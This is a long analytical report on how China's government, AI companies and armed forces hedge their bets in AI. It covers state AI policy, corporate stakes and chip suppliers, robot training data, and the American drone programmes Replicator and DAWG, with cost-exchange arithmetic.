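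Lu, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, makes the fullest argument for the policy. He thinks the American approach is so concentrated that it would be hard to change if it hit a bottleneck, whereas China avoids staking everything on one technical route. He concedes that China's approach is increasingly hard to coordinate and makes it hard to predict when breakthroughs will come. Lu was interpreting the policy in 2026, so his essay is weaker evidence of what officials intended than the measures they wrote in 2023.

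Officials have been less careful to choose independent paths. Embodied AI has many more dedicated policies and centres than brain-inspired AI, yet the industry ministry told developers to build robot brains on large AI models. Much of the embodied programme therefore depends on large models, the technology it is supposed to hedge against. Brain-inspired AI is a better hedge in this respect, but it plays a much smaller part in the plan.

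Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity, since American export controls on chips and smaller budgets prevent Chinese companies from matching American computing power. The companies have responded with more efficient models. Some activate only part of the network for each piece of text, a design called "mixture of experts". Others use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and can halve the memory that Alibaba's Qwen models need.

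Planners are also trying to get more out of existing machines. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina collection that a national computing network is meant to send work to underused data centres. Planners also want more organisations to move to large cloud companies, which allocate scarce chips more efficiently than scattered small data centres. Schaefer cites an estimate that the rate of cloud use is about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that have kept running their own machines.

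But China was spreading its bets before it ran short of chips. Washington imposed its broad chip controls in 2022, and CSET published a study of Chinese research linking AI and the brain in 2020. After the national AI plan of 2017, the government spent only about $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which paid for dozens of small research projects. The shortage is also now partly Beijing's choice, since it has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers.

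**Competition between local governments.** National leaders set a theme, and local governments compete to turn it into projects. After the March 2025 Government Work Report named embodied AI, about ten provinces and cities included it or intelligent robots in their own reports. Hannas and colleagues list innovation centres in nine cities. Local initiatives can also become national ones. Beijing and Shanghai set up humanoid robot centres in 2023, and both became national centres in 2024, before embodied AI appeared in a Government Work Report.

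Some of these centres are real parallel paths because they are trying different things. Shanghai's centre has built a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with one set of code. Wuhan is building a very large centre to collect data from physical robots. Beijing's centre is working on standards and a shared data set so that one AI "brain" can run on many machines. Chengdu's centre uses several small models that run on the robot itself, while its competitors often rely on a single large model that needs a lot of cloud computing. Chengdu's approach could be valuable if chips remain scarce, even if its robots are less capable.

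Local rivalry also leads cities to copy each other's projects. Centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Hefei and Chengdu all build humanoid robots, and several describe the same division between a "brain" that plans and a "cerebellum" that controls movement. Local governments also raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but the chips went into many smaller clusters, many of them underused. Competition between cities can therefore produce more attempts at the same idea without adding new ones, and it can leave the largest bet short of computing power.

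Each of the three explanations fits a different part of China's spread of bets. Brain-inspired AI looks most like a deliberate hedge, because it predates the chip controls and has few immediate customers. The chip shortage best explains the effort to make language models cheaper, while local rivalry accounts for many of the robot centres. None of them is needed to explain AI+, which a government worried about productivity and labour shortages would probably want anyway.

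### No national champion

Beijing has not picked one company to lead China to AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk weighed the evidence on both sides and found no central AGI project or national effort to pool resources for one. According to TIME, cities and regions "clamored to seed a local champion" among the start-ups known as the AI Tigers. The 2026 opinions on manufacturing, in CSET's translation, call for three to five general-purpose models, so officials seem to want several suppliers even when they choose which models to promote.

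Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most influential policy advisers in China doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Anyone with this view has good reason not to build a Manhattan Project around those methods, since it would concentrate the country's money on an approach they expect to fall short. Costigan thinks Beijing is signaling to companies that pursuing AGI should not become China's only approach to AI.

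Beijing has made a more concentrated bet on domestic chips. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes how officials make Chinese hardware the cheapest choice. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because companies need to support domestic hardware to win large public contracts.

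These incentives protect China against an embargo, but they also mean that slow progress on Chinese chips would hold back language models, robots and AI+ together. Sun asks what would happen if the technical bets behind the subsidies were wrong.

### Fast following and the race for the frontier

China's strongest laboratories treat AGI as a serious goal. According to ChinaTalk, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu has named AGI as Alibaba's ultimate goal. A single innovation centre in Shanghai hosted about 255 language-model companies in April 2025. Sceptics include Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

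Founders have reason to talk up their ambitions, so their spending is better evidence. In early 2025 ChinaTalk sided with those who doubted that China was racing, partly because Chinese companies were investing so little. It said that heavy, centralised investment would be a reason to reconsider. By 2026 Alibaba was spending much faster than it had promised, and Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public. This strengthens the case that Chinese companies are racing, but there is still little evidence that the state has joined them.

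Many of these companies also rely on fast following. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* describes a strategy of reproducing Western advances and giving away the resulting models, in the belief that the profits will go to those who apply AI. It also describes a separate effort to find breakthroughs that bypass language models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* found that the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

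Laboratories can copy a stronger AI model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale with its models. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their progress, because the method has limits and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

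Fast following prepares China for either outcome of the American bet on language models. If the models lead to AGI, Chinese companies are close enough behind to expand. If they disappoint, China has lost less money and still has its other paths. This strategy would be attractive if copying stayed cheap, but a laboratory can distil only from a model it can query. American companies could make copying harder by restricting access to their best models or keeping them for internal use. Chinese laboratories would then have to make more of the advances themselves, with fewer chips than their rivals.

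## How do companies hedge?

Companies hedge in AI by buying stakes in rivals, using more than one supplier of chips and funding several lines of research. Robot makers also hedge over how to train their robots. Most of these hedges protect a company that has backed the wrong partner or can't get enough chips, but few would help if the method nearly all the partners share stopped improving.

### Stakes in rivals

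Amazon develops its own AI models and chips, but it also owns parts of two competing laboratories, so it can still profit from either one's success if its own models fall behind. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report on Anthropic's stock-market listing, put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon also kept notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股* reported that Amazon also owns about 5% of OpenAI after investing $50 billion. Siegler's (2026) *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* calls such stakes "clear hedges" on the big companies' own AI work.

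Amazon's hedge has produced a large gain on paper. The company had put $18 billion into Anthropic by August 2026. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought before listing, a 14.7% stake would be worth about $206 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's capital budget for 2026. In April, Amazon valued its holding at $74.2 billion, based on a February valuation (Fortune, 2026). The stake's value could also fall quickly.

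Amazon also earns money from Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon also uses both laboratories to promote its Trainium chips.

Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI protect it if its own models lose to theirs. But because Amazon also supplies both companies, the stakes are a poorer hedge than they look. If demand for AI collapsed, Amazon would lose as both an investor and a supplier.

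Amazon's deal with OpenAI began partly as an option. In February 2026 Amazon invested $15 billion and promised another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions, such as going public or making a technical breakthrough. By August Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had not met the conditions. It agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so that other cloud companies could serve OpenAI. Amazon gave up the chance to wait for more evidence, apparently to win a large customer.

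The laboratories hedge against their backers as well. The Greek site InfoCom (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon as it reduced its dependence on Microsoft, its main backer. Microsoft, meanwhile, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Chip companies have less need to guess which laboratory will win because they can sell to all of them. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and $10 billion to Anthropic when Anthropic listed. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* reports that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC approved up to $500 million for each laboratory. These investments spread the investors' risk across customers but increase their exposure to AI as a whole.

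In China, Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also invests in competitors. In 2023 and 2024 it backed five start-ups that were building large general models: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two of them, Baichuan and 01.AI, have since moved away from such models (Chen, 2026, *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off*). Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, a much larger share than Amazon has in either American laboratory.

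Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in DeepSeek over two funding rounds, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, found in company records that Tencent contributed 9.57% of that partnership's money. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek is therefore about 1.7% from the second round and roughly 4% including the first.

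Tencent gets no votes for its investment in DeepSeek, and investors in DeepSeek's first funding round cannot sell for five years. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that only the national AI fund, which invested about $150 million, was exempt from both restrictions. Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic either. Such investors share in a laboratory's profits but cannot stop it from dropping a line of research they want continued.

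A company can also spread its money across AI laboratories while becoming more dependent on AI. *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026) describes Tencent moving venture money out of older internet companies and into AI. In July it sold part of its stake in the video company Kuaishou, days after joining a $3 billion funding round for Kuaishou's AI video unit. The battery maker CATL has put about 15 billion yuan into DeepSeek, but this stake diversifies the company because most of its business lies outside AI.

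### More than one supplier of chips

Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips partly to hedge against Nvidia's dominance, as Fortune (2025) reported. If Nvidia raises its prices or delivers late, they can move some work to their own chips, and having that option helps them in negotiations. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

Taiwan's TSMC manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and according to Fortune it is one of the companies that have made Amazon's. Having four chip suppliers therefore protects a laboratory well against a faulty design or a high price from one of them, but poorly against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan.

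DeepSeek is the clearest Chinese example of spreading work between chip suppliers. It now handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During a two-hour sample, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds. Caching let the chips reuse earlier calculations for most of the input, so they might perform worse on work that allows less reuse. DeepSeek's published software also runs on Nvidia's chips.

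DeepSeek compared the Huawei chip with an unnamed competitor. The competitor typically began to answer in 205 milliseconds, and few users would notice the difference in speed between the two. The gap in output was much larger. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei chip earned about 118 yuan an hour, 37% as much as the competitor, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The Huawei chip could still be a good deal if it costs less than 37% as much to buy and run, but DeepSeek did not publish its costs.

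Huawei chips are a weaker hedge for training new models than for running finished ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies have found training the hardest work to move off Nvidia's hardware. A Huawei-led team has used at least 1,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips to post-train a large DeepSeek model, which means refining it in the later stage of training. This shows that Huawei's chips can do some of the training, but not that they could replace Nvidia's for a whole frontier model.

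### Several lines of research

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has acknowledged that the company is betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and natural language. His remark does not show how DeepSeek divides its staff and chips among them.

DeepSeek's three paths give a model different ways to learn. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a model can practise mathematics and code without a person marking every answer. Images and video contain information that people seldom write down, such as how a cup tips over. Text covers the widest range of human knowledge. If one path stopped producing gains, DeepSeek could rely more on the others. But all three depend on similar neural networks and the same chips, so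 they would offer little protection if that kind of network reached its limits.

Other Chinese companies have chosen different mixtures of projects. According to Qian, MiniMax has long emphasised multimodal models, ByteDance and Tencent have invested more heavily in world models, and Zhipu prioritises coding agents while starting to invest in AI for machines. Yet Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all putting more effort into coding agents, which fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that rivals choose projects that are too alike.

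Companies have good reason to converge on coding. Customers already pay for coding agents, which can also speed up a company's research on any other path. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. A coding agent is likely to be worth building whichever path succeeds, while a world model may not earn anything for years.

In the United States, Google DeepMind builds world models alongside its language models, while World Labs, a start-up, focuses on world models. This is a concentrated bet for World Labs, but its shares can be a hedge for an investor who also owns shares in OpenAI.

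AI may make early research hedges cheaper. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. A company that could search this quickly might test many unusual ideas, though it would still need to pay for larger trials of the promising ones.

### Robots and their training data

Chinese robot makers are moving money from bodies to "brains", the software that lets a machine understand its surroundings and learn new tasks. Competition has pushed down the price of robot bodies, so manufacturers expect better profits from software, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News. UBTech, which makes humanoid robots, advertised a chief scientist job paying up to 124 million yuan ($18 million). Its competitor Unitree has about 30 researchers working on AI that predicts how objects behave, in addition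 to its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6, so it has both its own research and an outside supplier to fall back on.

Robot developers also have to decide where to get their training data. Chatbots learn from huge amounts of internet text, but there is no comparable collection of data on robots gripping objects or bending wires.

| Source of training data | Chinese example | Why a company might choose it | Main drawback |
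|---|---|---|---|
| People guide a robot through a task | Robbyant has 50,000 hours of guided movement | The data match what the robot can do | Each hour takes a person and a robot |
| People record their own work | Spirit AI has hired about 1,000 people to do this | It covers a wide range of everyday and industrial jobs | Human hands move differently from a robot's |
| Robots practise in a simulation | DexForce can prepare some industrial tasks in 6 to 8 hours | Practice is quick and easy to repeat | Simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones |

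Robbyant, which belongs to the financial technology company Ant Group, has the broadest hedge of the three. Its 160,000 hours of training material include 50,000 hours of guided movement. It trained its software on 20 robot configurations from 17 brands, so it depends less on any one type of robot succeeding. This costs more than specialising, and X Square, another robotics company, thinks data quality matters more than variety.

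DexForce has made a narrower choice that may suit factories. It reports success rates above 99.9% in certain precision tasks. Spirit AI's robots, which connect flexible wires at a CATL battery plant, succeed more than 99% of the time. These figures come from different tasks that the companies know well, so they don't show which kind of data would best prepare a robot for an unfamiliar job.

The American company Generalist is trying to reduce the data that each new task requires. Its GEN-1.5 model completed about 60% of simple tasks after a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. If that rate improves, a robot maker that chose the wrong market could switch to other tasks cheaply. But Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, expects reliable products to arrive years after impressive demonstrations, so a company needs enough money to survive until then.

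### When chips or money run short

American export controls have made a second supplier much more important to Chinese companies. Amazon can choose between its own chip and Nvidia's for each job, but a Chinese company may have to use Huawei's because it cannot legally buy the best alternative. Even a chip that earns 37% as much can therefore be worth having.

The controls also limit how well companies can hedge by buying from Huawei. In April 2026 ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all discussing Ascend 950 orders with Huawei, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Reuters story. Huawei planned to deliver about 750,000 of one version of the chip that year, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment made it hard to produce more. If all three companies use Huawei as their backup, a production problem there would hurt them all at once. DeepSeek also depends on Huawei's production. It expected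 to cut the price of its V4-Pro model when Huawei increased production, Fortune (2026) reported.

Scarce chips also push companies towards research that needs fewer of them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that China's research shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently after the 2022 export controls. They also found that developers copied language-model software projects to work on them more often around major American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States.

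The difference is large in relative terms, but 0.143 is only one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. Many other things were happening in AI at the time, so the study shows an association and cannot prove that the controls caused the change. Its explanation is still plausible, because a company that can download and adapt a model does not have to worry that a foreign supplier will cut off access.

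When resources shrink, companies usually protect the work that brings in money and cut side projects the most. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, of which 850 serve paying customers and 150 test unusual methods. If it loses 15% of its chips and keeps serving all its customers, it must stop the tests. It then has no hedge, perhaps just when its main method is disappointing investors.

More money would not fully solve this problem for DeepSeek, which has raised about 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds but still cannot buy the best American chips. Chinese robot companies may also run short of money, now that it is harder for them to go public. A company that must show sales quickly will probably keep the robot that already works in a factory and drop research that might take five years.

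### Why a company's hedge may not protect its country

Buying shares in an existing laboratory changes who gains or loses from its work, but doesn't by itself create another path for the country. In the earlier example of five laboratories that share one method, the country has a 77.5% chance of success whoever owns the shares. An investor with a stake in one laboratory has a 40% chance of owning part of a success, and a stake in a second raises this to 60%.

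The investment helps the country only if the money changes what the laboratories do. Amazon's $50 billion may let OpenAI train models that it could not otherwise afford. That would strengthen the main approach, but it would not protect Amazon or the country if the shared method is wrong.

Using a foreign supplier can reduce a company's risk while making its country more dependent on foreign technology. DeepSeek is safer if its software works on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips than if it works only on Huawei's. But every important service that runs on Nvidia's chips is a risk for Beijing, because Washington could cut off the supply. Similarly, GPT-6 gives Unitree an alternative to its own software, but it could make Chinese robots depend on an American company.

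*DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the move to Huawei as progress towards self-reliance and calls its cost-effectiveness world-class. DeepSeek's figures do not support that last claim, because they show much lower output per chip and leave out costs. But a government may reasonably accept a worse chip to avoid a foreign embargo, even though a company that could still buy Nvidia's chips would prefer to use both.

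American companies can create the same problem in the other direction when they use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese open models in scientific papers, while American patents almost never do. They suspect that legal and political caution keeps companies from mentioning the models in patents. If so, Washington would underestimate how much American companies rely on Chinese models by looking only at patents.

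Sometimes a company without a hedge adds more to its country's options than one with several. World Labs could lose everything if world models fail, but it gives the United States another path if language models stall. A hedge can help both the company and the country when it builds something new. Alibaba has put about 7.6 billion yuan into the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT since 2021, and its stake was worth more than 140 billion yuan in July 2026. The investment also helped finance a domestic supplier that other Chinese companies can use.

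## How do armed forces hedge with autonomous weapons and vehicles?

Armed forces usually hedge by keeping a few costly ships and aircraft and adding many cheap, partly autonomous drones, boats and vehicles, in case the costly ones prove too vulnerable or too few. American officials have argued for this since at least 2022, but they have delivered far fewer systems than they planned, and the huge increase they want for 2027 now looks unlikely to arrive in full. China is building warships and missiles alongside drones, but it has not explained whether one is a hedge for the other.

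Attack drones are attractive as a hedge because they cost far less than warships. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Republican majority's spending bill, lists an extra $1.9 billion for a second destroyer. The same sum would buy 38,000 attack drones at $50,000 each, the top of the price range that Newsinfo, a Russian news site, gives for drones like Iran's Shahed. The drones can't hunt submarines or shoot down ballistic missiles, so they don't replace the destroyer. But they hedge against an enemy learning to sink a destroyer with one missile, since that enemy would still have to learn how to stop 38,000 drones.

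The Pentagon calls autonomous weapons and vehicles "attritable" if they are cheap enough to lose. They are a good hedge only if they fail for different reasons than crewed ships do.

### The American idea

In June 2022 Mike Brown described a "hedge" he had drawn up with Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the chief of naval research. Brown was the outgoing director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that he wanted weapons that were "Small, Unmanned, Many, and Smart" to complement large ones. One reason, quoted in Wash100's *Michael Brown*, was that adversaries had stolen the designs of some large American weapons, but new kinds of weapon could still surprise them.

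In *Move Fast and Scale*, Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy secretary of defense at the time, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman recall that the House proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" for DIU to manage in fiscal year 2024. Congress eventually gave DIU $983 million in total and let it spend part of the money on research, purchases or maintenance as needed, though it normally fixes the purpose in advance. This flexibility is useful in a hedge because planners can put more money into whichever system turns out to work.

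In the Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), Bryan Clark and Dan Patt proposed a "hedge force", made up mainly of uncrewed systems, whose only job would be to slow a sudden Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This would give American bombers, submarines and missile launchers more targets and better chances to hit them. Clark and Patt compared the force with other approaches in a simulation, and expected it to cost less than enlarging or improving the main force. Their results depend on untested assumptions, such as how many drones would get through Chinese defences.

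Clark and Patt (2024) acknowledged that their plan runs against decades of practice. Since the Soviet Union fell, the Pentagon has preferred standard units that it can send anywhere. Drones built for the Taiwan Strait might be of little use in the Baltic, so a planner who buys them gives up some flexibility.

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the U.S. Navy, introduced his "Hedge Strategy" in speeches in January 2026 (Defense Daily, *CNO’s New Hedge Strategy Uses “Tailored Forces” To Underpin Upcoming Strategic Guidance*) and included it in the Navy's Fighting Instructions on 9 February. He would keep the most advanced ships and add "tailored forces", which are groups of crewed and uncrewed vessels, aircraft and supply bases for particular dangers. He describes those dangers as "too consequential to ignore but too unlikely to drive our overall fleet design" (MeriTalk, 2026).

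Caudle started with Taiwan but has extended the idea to any choke point, including the Strait of Hormuz. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an attack, large numbers of uncrewed systems would do as much damage as possible while traditional ships moved into position.

Brown worried that the main weapons might no longer work as expected, while Clark and Patt mostly want to insure against one especially demanding war, over Taiwan. Brown's concern calls for drones in every theatre, but a hedge for Taiwan could be a single stockpile in the western Pacific. Caudle seems to share both concerns. Janes (2026) reported him saying that the Navy could no longer rely on having superior capabilities.

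### What Replicator delivered

Hicks announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. To deter China, she wanted the armed forces to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months.

*Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024) reported that Hicks had about $1 billion for Replicator over two years. She described the cost as about 0.5% of the defence budget, but $500 million a year is about 0.06% of a budget of more than $800 billion.

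Officials usually check military needs, choose systems and find suppliers one after another, which can take one to two years. Hicks's team moved faster by doing much of this at once, and chose the first systems in December 2023. The Pentagon began delivering them in May 2024. That November it announced a second group, which included cheap long-range strike weapons, small drones for infantry companies and software to let different machines work together.

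By Replicator's deadline in August 2025, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme, still called it "mission accomplished" in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), pointing out that his team had also put thousands on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* notes a former official's estimate that only hundreds had reached the forces, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is secret. Since the goal was to field the systems, not just order them, Replicator almost certainly missed its date. Hicks and Sherman left office in January 2025 and don't know why deliveries lagged or whether they later caught up.

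Hicks and Sherman make a better case for Replicator as an option that led to larger purchases. More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence suppliers. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a law passed in July 2025 put another $4 billion to $8 billion into the same kinds of weapon. But they are judging their own programme, and the war in Ukraine would probably have increased spending on drones anyway.

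| Effort | What officials set out to buy | Money | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator 1 (2023) | Thousands of attritable systems by August 2025 | About $1bn over two years | Hundreds delivered by the deadline, thousands on order |
| Replicator 2 (2024) | Defences against small drones at important bases | Not published | A counter-drone task force took it over in August 2025 and announced a first purchase in January 2026 |
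| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (2025) | Larger strike drones and small uncrewed boats | $225.9m in 2026, about $54bn requested for 2027 | It took over Replicator 1; Congress has not settled its 2027 budget |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (planned) | One headquarters for the services' drone efforts | Not settled | Target date of 1 October 2027 |

The request for the Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is almost as large as the $57.2 billion sought for the whole Marine Corps, according to *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* in the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset. DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. A Pentagon official said in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* that it would buy heavily at first, then cut back to a level that kept factories open without producing too many drones.

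The Pentagon is now unlikely to get most of that sum. The money depended on a reconciliation bill, and in early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that such a bill was probably no longer possible. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Vought still hopes to find the money through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

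Senate Republicans have offered an extra $3 billion for DAWG in the ordinary budget. That is less than 6% of the request but more than 13 times what the group received in 2026. They argue in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money gives manufacturers little reason to build factories. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation bill, the government had committed only half of the bill's defence money. A smaller sum that arrives every year might therefore produce more drones than its size suggests.

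Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned command on 30 September 2026, and his staff intend to send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But support in Congress looks weak, judging by the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

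The new command may not control the largest drones. The Air Force is running its own programme for uncrewed combat aircraft and expects at least 500 by 2032. It is keeping several options open, with two companies competing to build the aircraft and six developing the software. Mark Cancian of CSIS told reporters that "drone" can mean a $500 quadcopter or a $150 million surveillance aircraft. A large drone budget may therefore include little money for cheap weapons.

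### A cost-exchange example

Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends with what a defender spends to stop the attack. Hegseth's staff have made "winning the cost exchange" part of the new command's mission.

Shahed-type drones cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each, while press reports often put the price of a Patriot missile at about $4 million. At $35,000 per drone, an attacker spends $3.5 million to send 100. A defender who fires one $4 million interceptor at each drone spends $400 million, about 114 times as much.

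A defender may still be right to fire a $4 million interceptor at a drone. Senate Republicans have set aside $812 million for two radars for the THAAD missile-defence system, or $406 million each. If a drone has more than about a 1% chance of destroying one of these radars, the expected damage exceeds the cost of the interceptor.

The larger danger is running out of interceptors. A defender with 100 can't stop the 101st drone, which costs the attacker only another $35,000. Replacing the interceptors could take years, and the Senate committee already considers American munitions stocks too low.

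The cost ratio is even worse for a defender who leaves a radar unprotected. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS specialist in future war, described $100,000 drones destroying multi-million-dollar radars in the conflict with Iran. At that price, an attacker could lose about 4,000 drones for every THAAD radar destroyed and still break even.

An interceptor that cost $100,000 would reduce the defender's cost disadvantage from 114 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and a jammer that stopped dozens of drones could reverse it. The Senate bill includes $220 million for more Coyote systems, which can shoot down drones, and $500 million for passive protection of bases. An American hedge built on cheap drones would lose much of its value if China improved its defences in similar ways.

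### Objections and replies

Small quadcopters can't fly across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An armed force has to carry its short-range drones close to the fight, probably on the same ships and aircraft whose possible loss is the reason for the hedge. If those transports can't get through, the main force and its hedge both fail.

Supporters can reply that larger drones fly much farther. LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, first saw combat in March 2026, against Iran. The Pentagon could also place drones and uncrewed boats near Taiwan before a war. That would solve the transport problem if allies agreed to host them, but China might attack the storage sites first.

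Caudle expects an enemy to disrupt communications, and a remotely controlled drone is useless once jamming cuts its radio link. Armed forces usually respond by giving drones more autonomy, so that they can finish their missions alone. But software then makes decisions that a person otherwise would, and the rules are out of date. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, agreed that its directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

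Software doesn't remove the need for shared systems. An earlier article in War on the Rocks argued for a military hedging strategy but noted that a varied force would still need common communications, intelligence and cyber defences. Investing in these makes sense in almost any scenario, but a successful attack on the common network could disable drones and warships at once.

Hicks and Sherman write that Iran, Ukraine and Russia now routinely make tens of thousands of attritable systems (ones cheap enough to lose in combat) a month. The U.S. Replicator program delivered hundreds in two years. In November 2025 the U.S. Army announced that it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years, or about 28,000 a month even if it takes three.

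A large stockpile of drones may not be the right answer, because drones quickly become obsolete as each side adapts. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, rather than for one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It may be better to buy enough drones to train with and pay factories to stay ready to make more, much like buying an option. But China could start a war before the factories had time to expand.

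A government could use its cheap drones as an excuse to let its main force, including ships and missile stocks, decline. In 2023 and early 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, warned the Pentagon not to fund Replicator with money meant for long-range missiles. Hicks assured him that she would not, and the department looked for accounts with money to spare.

Clark and Patt argue that a cheap force for Taiwan would let the Pentagon keep more of its other units, because it would not have to redesign everything for one war. Their argument holds only if Congress doesn't treat the hedge as a way to save money.

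So far, the main force has more often crowded out the hedge than the reverse. The Navy spent years developing a carrier-based drone for surveillance and attack, but ended up with the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels crewed aircraft. Hicks and Sherman relate the widespread view that the Navy resisted a drone that threatened its traditional way of fighting, although they allow that the decision may have been sound. The Senate bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with $42 billion for ships and $47.2 billion for munitions. At that size, the hedge can't be depriving the main force of the money it needs. It could have competed with the main force for funding if Congress had taken the $53.6 billion out of a fixed defence budget.

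China's DJI has dominated the market for small commercial drones and many of their components, which left the Pentagon trying to avoid a largely Chinese supply chain. Dependence on Chinese parts is the hedge's most damaging weakness, because China would have every reason to stop exports in the war for which the United States was buying the drones. One purpose of the Pentagon's Replicator programme was to give American and allied suppliers enough orders to grow. Their parts will probably cost more at first, which would make the cost exchange less favourable.

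### China's parallel course

China's effort is most visible in its shipyards. *The Next National Defense Strategy*, published by the U.S. Army War College, reports that China launched 30 navy ships and 689 large commercial ships in 2023. American yards launched nine navy ships and no large commercial ships. But China's fleet carries only about half as many missiles as the American fleet. Clark argues that China's navy and rocket force, both the largest in the world, could keep Taiwan's allies away long enough for a blockade or an attempted invasion.

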